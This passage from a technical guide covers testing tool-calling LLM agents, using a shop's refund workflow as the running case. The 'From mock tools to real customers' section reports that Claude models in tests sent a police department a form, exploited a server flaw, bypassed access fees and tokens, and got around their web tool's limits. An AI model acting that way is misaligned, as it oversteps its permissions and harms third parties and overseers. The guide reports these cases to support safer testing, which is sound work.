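To test training as a cause, Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 2,000 requests. Some copies practised only with the original schema and others with seven schemas in rotation. Some learned by imitating correct examples, and others by reinforcement learning, in which successful runs earn a reward. The table gives the change in success in points, averaged over three training runs:

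| Schema | Before training | Examples, original only | Examples, seven schemas | Rewards, original only | Rewards, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| One merged tool | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Twelve merged tools | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Look up parameters first | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Training on the original tools barely improved performance on the hardest schemas, while training that included those schemas improved it a great deal. The copies started out identical and were trained on the same requests, so the schemas used in training caused the difference. In a separate experiment, training improved performance by 8.8 points on new combinations of familiar changes, but little or not at all on new kinds of change. This is the best evidence that a model can be good at a task and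 still depend on the interface it was trained with.

Training a model to imitate examples with the original schema also lowered its score with twelve merged tools by 26 points. Training on one interface can therefore make a model worse at another, as Ronacher suspects happened to the newer Claude models. But his hypothesis is about reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning on the original schema had no such effect.

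Another experiment came close to testing the role of a forgiving harness. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B on the transaction schema alone, then tested them on the schema that requires a lookup first. Success on the lookup schema rose from 7% to 49% when the training environment rejected invalid calls, but stayed below 10% when it executed them anyway.

That fits the idea that a model doesn't learn to follow schemas carefully in a forgiving harness. But training in the forgiving environment merely failed to improve the model, whereas Ronacher saw newer models do worse than older ones. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and two other runs with rejections, under a slightly different training setting, averaged only 20%. The result is only weak support for his hypothesis, and the model tested was far smaller than Opus 4.8.

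### Descriptions that attract one model and not another

The wording of a tool's description can also affect models differently. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models and found that editing a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than ten times as often as an identical tool with the original description.

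The first version of the study, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, explains the method and gives detailed figures for these two models. Each test offered a model two copies of one tool, with a sentence added to the description of one copy. Every test ran in both orders, because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited copy as the original:

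| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| a claim to be the most effective function, to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is maintained." | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| an example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Telling the model to call the tool whenever possible worked on both GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Saying that someone maintains the tool had a large effect on GPT-4.1 and none on Qwen. Since the copies were otherwise identical, the added sentence must have caused the shift. The experiment can't show why GPT-4.1 responds to the claim about maintenance. Both models are now old, so the ratios may not hold for current ones.

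If the shop's two models choose differently between `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit`, a harmless-looking phrase in one tool's description could be the cause. The tester can delete such phrases one at a time and rerun both models. Either choice was correct in the experiment, but in the shop a model that preferred the wrong tool would give a customer store credit instead of a refund.

### A direction inside the model

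With open-weight models, researchers can look for the cause inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues searched the activations for what determines whether a model calls a tool or answers in text.

They built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. With "write", the model called a tool, and with "discuss", it answered directly. For Qwen3-8B they recorded the activations at layer 24, just before the model produced its first token, and averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

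```
direction = average of (activation with "write" − activation with "discuss")
```

The result is a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activations or subtract from them while it ran. The table shows how often this reversed the model's decision:

| Requests to Qwen3-8B | Adding it turned text into a call | Subtracting it turned a call into text |
|---|---|---|
| new coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
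| web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| long customer-service conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |

In the customer-service conversations, a random list of numbers of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. Six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families each had their own direction that worked the same way, though less well in some tests. Granite-3.3-8B's direction, for example, reversed only 43% of decisions outside coding.

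Gong and colleagues also traced the tendency to call a tool to the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. On neutral requests, Qwen3-8B had an 85% chance of beginning a tool call. The chance fell to almost zero without that part and was close to 100% with that part alone. Verbs such as "discuss" then suppressed the tendency. The format instructions usually come from the model's template rather than from the developer, so two models might start with different tendencies even if the developer sends them the same tool descriptions.

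These experiments show that an internal state controls whether a model calls a tool, but they don't cover which tool it chooses, what arguments it sends or the order of its calls. The researchers also selected coding pairs in which the verb reversed the decision, which may have made the mechanism look simpler than it is elsewhere. They did not use the direction to explain why one model calls a tool where another doesn't. To do that, a tester could send both models the same request, then check whether a change of wording that makes the second model act like the first also moves the second model's activations along its own direction. This requires access to the activations, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their commercial models.

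## Correcting the fault, deciding on release and retesting

Once a tester knows what triggers a fault, the shop has to choose a remedy. Some remedies change the text the model reads, so their effect depends on the model. Others change the code that runs when the model calls a tool, and that code applies the same rules to every model.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the wrong one of two similar tools | rewrite both descriptions | tools whose purposes really overlap |
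| follows a description that is wrong | correct the description or the code | a model that ignores a correct description |
| breaks the schema | strict mode | valid calls with the wrong meaning |
| sends the wrong amount | check the amount in the tool, or remove the parameter | a refund for the wrong order |
| refunds before verifying | make the refund tool demand proof of verification | an agent that never verifies and so never refunds |
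| skips steps in a long procedure | give the model one step at a time | decisions that need a view of later steps |
| gives up after an error | name the next tool in the error message | errors the agent has no tool to repair |

### Rewriting tool descriptions

Rewriting a description is usually the fix that takes the least work. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) tested automatic rewriting on a Microsoft chat agent that routes requests to nine skills, each with a description much like a tool's. They gave a language model one skill's description, along with requests wrongly sent to that skill and requests it had missed, and the model rewrote the description once. The agent's F1 score then averaged 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for hand-tuned descriptions. Tuning one skill took 120 minutes by hand and 3.8 minutes automatically.

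These scores don't show how much a good description helps, because each test replaced only one of the nine descriptions. Even a description that a model wrote from little more than the skill's name scored 78.4%. The gains were larger on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools with rough original descriptions. When the agent had to search the whole collection, one rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points, and up to ten rounds of rewriting raised it by 4.65. The shop can therefore stop after one rewrite and use the time saved to test the result.

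That test needs new cases. For two of Microsoft's skills, rewriting raised the score by about 30 points on the requests used for tuning, but by much less on other requests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these skills' purposes overlapped with those of other skills, which no wording can fix. The evidence is weak, since both skills scored slightly above the hand-tuned versions in the main comparison. But the shop could easily have this problem. If its policy allows both a refund and store credit for a lost parcel, a model can't tell from the descriptions of `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit` which to use. The shop needs a rule, such as "refund the order unless the customer asks for a voucher".

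The shop should also tune its descriptions with the list of tools that the deployed agent will see. Descriptions that Zhou and colleagues had tuned for a short, fixed list gained at most 1 point when the agent searched the whole collection, while descriptions tuned for that search gained 3.7 to 4.5 points.

A clearer tool description can help models from several companies. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model to improve a description from its existing text and schema, without running the tool. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the new descriptions raised success on tasks with several steps from 33.5% to 44.6%, but on single-step tasks only from 59.2% to 60.7%. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the method also reportedly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.39 points and Gemini 3 Pro preview's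 by 1.43. Those gains were small, and newer models have replaced all three. Some phrases still affect only one model, so after a rewrite the shop should retest every model it might use.

Guo and colleagues warn that their rewriting model may invent limits that the server doesn't enforce. The original definition of `issue_refund` doesn't give a unit for the amount, so a rewriter that sees only the definition might add "amount in euros" and cause both models to underpay. Someone who knows the payment code has to check every fact a rewrite adds.

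### Descriptions that do not match the code

Sometimes the model follows a tool's description correctly, but the description is wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code did. Other descriptions left out an effect, as when a weather tool also stores the user's query. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools.

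A language model made these judgments, so the rate is an estimate. To reduce bias, Shi and colleagues used one prompt to ask whether the description and the code agreed, and another to ask for inconsistencies. If the answers conflicted, they used a further prompt to decide between them.

The shop can do the same for its four tools, and it can also run a check that doesn't need a model. A developer copies the test database, calls one tool, and records every change to the tables and every outgoing message. If this shows that `issue_refund` already emails the customer, an agent that follows its instructions will send a second email with `send_notice`, and replacing the model won't help. The developer has to either remove the email from the code, or mention it in the description and drop the separate notice.

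### Strict mode and checks inside the tool

Strict mode takes little effort to switch on, and it stopped the invented fields in Ronacher's case. But it doesn't check whether the values make sense, so a refund of 42 cents for an order of €42.50 still passes.

Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested for the same limit in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* by giving a model identical tool rules, either in prose or as a formal schema. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that made no sense for the task. This is weak evidence, because the model had only half a billion parameters and completed no task in either condition. The schemas were also only included in the prompt, not enforced while the model wrote. The better argument for the limit is that a schema describes all possible refunds, so it can't contain the total of one particular order.

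The tool's own code can look up that total. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a simpler kind of check, used in an MCP server for electron microscopes. Before any command reaches the instrument, the server compares each argument with physical limits. If a model's call sets a tilt of 95° and the limit is 80°, the server rejects the call, regardless of its wording, and names the faulty field.

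A range check catches only impossible values. A tilt of 40° would pass when the user wanted 4°, and so would a 42-cent refund in a shop that sells postcards. For refunds, the tool should compare the amount with the order or, better, calculate it.

### Putting the required order into code

The shop can enforce its order constraint in the same place. It changes `verify_identity` so that a successful check returns a `verification_id`, and it rewrites the refund tool to require that value:

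```python
def issue_refund(order_id, verification_id):
    order = orders[order_id]
    check = successful_checks.get(verification_id)
    if check is None or check.customer_id != order.customer_id:
        return error("Nothing was paid. Call verify_identity first.")
    if order.status != "lost":
        return error("Nothing was paid. This order is not lost.")
    return pay_once(key=order_id, cents=order.total_cents)
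```

The model can't refund before verifying, or usefully request both calls in one turn, because it doesn't have the identifier yet. If it invents an identifier, the server finds no matching check and rejects the refund. The identifier should expire after a few minutes so that one from an old conversation doesn't work.

`pay_once` stands for a payment function that pays only if no payment with the same key exists, and otherwise returns the result of the earlier payment. If a refund confirmation gets lost and the model tries again, the customer is still refunded only once. The tool no longer has an `amount` parameter, so no model can confuse euros with cents. A shop that also gives partial refunds would need a separate tool with its own limits.

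Developers can test such code without a language model, which makes the results much easier to interpret. Dos Reis and Dravid ran 120 tests without a model, and all of them passed every time. They also had 15 tests with a local model, of which 12 to 15 passed, depending on the run. All the tests used a simulated microscope, so the results don't cover faults in a real one.

The code can't make the agent do its job. A model that never calls `verify_identity` will break no rules, but it won't refund anyone either. Another model may refund the wrong order when two of a customer's orders are lost, or tell an impostor that the money is on its way.

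### Moving the whole procedure into a tool

A developer can go further and put the entire calculation or procedure into one tool, leaving the model only to choose the tool and its inputs. In May 2026, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, tested this on measurements of the light that a semiconductor gives off at different laser powers. The main result was an exponent that describes how the brightness grows with the power. Their tool contained one researcher's exact method. Three commercial models received the same data and a request in plain language, and wrote their own analysis code. Each system ran four times:

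| System | Runs with a valid result | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| fixed tool | 4 | 1.025 in every run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | about 0.24, from the wrong part of the spectrum |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs, finding one peak in the first run and two in the others. Claude was more consistent but usually analysed the wrong peak. The study still counted Claude's results as valid.

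The comparison favours the tool because only the tool contained the researcher's method. A fairer test would have given the models the method in writing. The study also covers only one dataset, and four identical runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 53%. The calculation inside the tool gives the same result each time because it is ordinary code, but the model could still choose the wrong tool or input in a fifth run.

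Adamidis and colleagues report times that are useful for planning. They needed at most three interviews of about half an hour each to learn a procedure, and around an hour to write the first version of a tool. Most of the work was checking the tool with the researcher. Seven of her thirty answers contradicted the first version, which, for example, used the wrong quality threshold.

For the shop, this would mean a single tool, `refund_lost_parcel`, that checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, pays the refund and sends the notice, always in that sequence. It suits a procedure that rarely changes. If customers often want a replacement, a voucher or a partial refund, the developer has to write a branch for every case that the model was supposed to handle.

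### One step at a time

Another remedy is to keep the separate tools but give the model the instructions one step at a time. In *One Step at a Time* (October 2026), Schabert and Peters had an MCP server release one step of a written procedure, wait for the model to report what it had done, and then release the next. They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt. In the table, a run "followed the procedure" if it called at least half of the expected tools. The arrows show the change from the whole procedure to single steps.

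| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and answered correctly | All correct answers | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

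Only the smallest model clearly improved at giving correct answers that followed the procedure. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall, partly because they could no longer skip the work and guess. Runs also took more than twice as long because the server resent the growing conversation at each step. Many providers can store the repeated part of the prompt, which would reduce the cost.

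The results depended on the kind of procedure more than the averages suggest. The share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure rose by 39.8 points in detecting fake web traffic, where models had often ignored the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, where the procedure branches and a model needs to see later steps.

The evidence that models followed the procedure better also depends on the lenient threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the share of runs that passed fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The measure ignores the order of calls. A model that reports "identity verified" without making the verification call may receive the refund step anyway, unless the server checks the report against the trace.

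Separate steps make faults easier to locate. In a pilot run on customer-service cases, single steps scored 14 points below the whole procedure. The records pointed to two steps whose decision rules were in the wrong order, so models sent cases to a supervisor before checking whether they were already solved. A language model reordered the rules in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

The refund procedure has only four calls and one important branch, so the shop probably doesn't need this remedy. It would make more sense for a small model following a thirty-step manual.

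### Blocking wrong calls in the harness

If the shop can't change a server's code, its harness can check each call against the order rules before running it. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of doing this in AgentLTL. In the first setting, the harness blocked a wrong call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it with the same arguments. In the second, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. These are the average compliance scores, in per cent:

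| Model | No blocking | Warning | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 |

Warnings raised the scores of five of the seven models, by as much as 27 points, and slightly lowered those of the two that had started highest. Elkoussy and Perez write that forced stopping was the worst setting for four models, but by the scores in the table it was the worst for three. A run that stops early can't make the remaining required calls, so it loses points that a warned model can recover. For Qwen3.5-397B, however, forced stopping was the best setting.

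Neither setting suits the shop's absolute rules without changes. The warning setting would let a refund go to an impostor if the model persisted after the warning. That was rare in the experiment, but even one such payment would break the shop's rules. The shop should block an early refund every time, return a warning that identifies the missing call, and pass the case to an employee after a few attempts. The study didn't test this combination.

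Stopping a run can also do harm. If the harness ends it after the refund but before the notice, the customer has the money but no explanation. Elkoussy and Perez note that a stop in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. The employee who takes over needs the trace to see which steps have already happened.

### The release decision

Suppose the shop has corrected the refund tool, rewritten the descriptions and chosen a model. It should set its release conditions before the final test, and run that test on cases not used to develop the fixes. The numbers below are examples, and a shop with larger refunds would want stricter ones.

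| Condition | How to check it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| no refund before a successful identity check | traces of 300 runs in which the check fails or the customer demands to skip it | no violation |
| never two refunds for one order | payment records from 300 runs with repeated requests and lost confirmations | no violation |
| success rate | 400 different cases, one run each | lower end of the 95% interval at least 90% |
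| final database state | comparison with the expected state | correct in every run that counts as a success |
| truthful reply | comparison with the trace | correct in every run that counts as a success |

When the server's code enforces the rules, a violation of either absolute condition means that the code has a bug. The shop should still count the calls that the server refused. A refused refund does no damage, so it doesn't have to block the release. But if a model attempts an early refund in one run out of ten, a single mistake in the server code would expose the shop to a fault it already knows about.

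For the success rate, the average alone isn't enough. Wilson's formula gives the lower end of the interval for a success rate p in n independent cases:

```
lower end = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)
z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

Three tests with the same success rate can then lead to different decisions:

| Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
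| 38 of 40 | 95% | 83.5% to 98.6% | no |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 88.8% to 97.8% | no |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 92.4% to 96.7% | yes, if the other conditions hold |

A "no" in the first two rows means that the shop doesn't know enough yet, and more cases could change the answer. The shop should decide the new, larger number of cases in advance rather than add cases until the result passes.

The database check compares the whole database with the state that a correct run would leave. If the lost parcel A1043 cost €40.00, there should be one new payment of 4000 cents, one new notice and a refund mark on the order, and nothing else should have changed. A script that checks only A1043 would miss a second refund that the agent issued for A1034 by mistake. The shop still needs the trace to check the order of the calls.

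### From mock tools to real customers

Mock tools are enough for testing which call a model makes and how it reads a result. They are less useful for testing a whole case, because their prepared answers don't change after the agent issues a refund. The next stage is a simulated system that runs the real server code with invented customers and a payment service in test mode. If the agent refunds an order in this system and then looks it up, the record shows the refund.

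The simulation should share as much code as possible with the live system. dos Reis and Dravid's simulated microscope uses the same schemas and argument checks as a real one would, so both reject the same calls. If the shop writes separate checks for its simulation, it may test rules that the live server doesn't have.

Skipping this stage and letting the agent use live tools under supervision can lead to unintended actions on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, in tests and in everyday use at the company, Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

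The case involving the form is closest to the shop's situation. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it might "have information regarding this case". Submitting a form takes one valid call, and the people who receive it can't tell that it came from a test. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

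In the shop, the equivalent accident would be a test agent emailing real customers about refunds they never requested. Telling the agent "this is only a test" doesn't prevent this. The test system should have no live passwords or payment keys, its network should block outside addresses, and `send_notice` should deliver to an internal mailbox. A tester should also try to reach outside systems from within the test system, since setup mistakes are common. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found several misconfigured test environments that its models had made use of, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

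Live use can then begin in small steps:

1. The agent receives copies of real requests, but its refund and email tools are mocks and employees handle the customers. The shop compares the agent's decisions with theirs.
2. The agent handles real cases, and an employee approves each refund after seeing the result of the identity check, the order's total in euros and the order's status.
3. The agent issues refunds below a set amount to a small share of customers without approval.

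At any step, one violation of an absolute rule should switch off the refund tool until the shop has found the cause.

Live use is too slow to replace the earlier tests. If the shop issues 100 refunds a day and gives the agent 5% of them, it needs 60 days to collect 300 refunds, and very few of those customers will be impostors. This stage is useful mainly because real customers make requests that the tester didn't think of. The shop should add each failure to its test cases.

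### Retesting after a change

A new model, backend or tool description makes a new system, and the old test results no longer apply to it. armincat (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, shows what can happen when a company changes only the model. Funnel assigned each new task in its internal data agent at random to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
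|---|---|---|
| Average time per model call | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |
| Average time for the whole task | 14% longer | reference |

GLM answered more than twice as fast but made 66% more tool calls (the averages in the table are rounded), so it took longer to finish. It repeated the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept sending the query to get the rest. Every repeated query succeeded, so a monitor that counts errors would not have detected the problem.

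The article doesn't give the number of tasks, so the 66% is hard to judge. If GLM had 100 tasks, those two runs alone would have added almost four calls to its average. But the causes are specific enough to be useful. Some saved instructions named database tables that didn't exist, the tool didn't make clear that its result was a preview, and nothing limited repeated calls. Opus had worked around most of these faults, so Funnel hadn't noticed them. Funnel kept GLM and now uses its successor, GLM-5.3.

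The shop can add the missing safeguards before it changes models. Its tools should state when a result is incomplete and how to get the rest. The harness should stop a run that repeats a call with the same arguments several times and gets the same result each time, and it should limit the total number of calls. For a task that needs four calls, a limit of 15 leaves room for a few errors.

Every change calls for the full release test, but the shop can save time by starting with the tests most likely to fail:

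| Change | Test first |
|---|---|
| model | order of calls, repeated calls and typical failures in long tasks |
| backend or host | a short trial with full-sized schemas, then the share of malformed and missing calls |
| one tool's description | the choice between that tool and all similar ones |
| new tool | requests that the agent used to send to the existing tools |
| server code | database changes compared with the description |

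When the model changes, the shop should also test without the fixes it made for the old one. EasyTool, an earlier method for rewriting tool descriptions, was designed for models such as the original ChatGPT. When Guo and colleagues used it with GPT-4.1 on one benchmark, the agent did worse than with the original descriptions. An instruction that stopped the old model from refunding too early may likewise make a new one ask for proof of identity repeatedly.

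Some changes come from outside the shop. An outside MCP server can change a tool description overnight, so the harness should save the tool definitions from the last release test and not run if the current ones differ. A host may also change its backend without notice. To detect this, the shop can run a small set of fixed cases in the simulated system every day and compare the tool calls with those from the release test.
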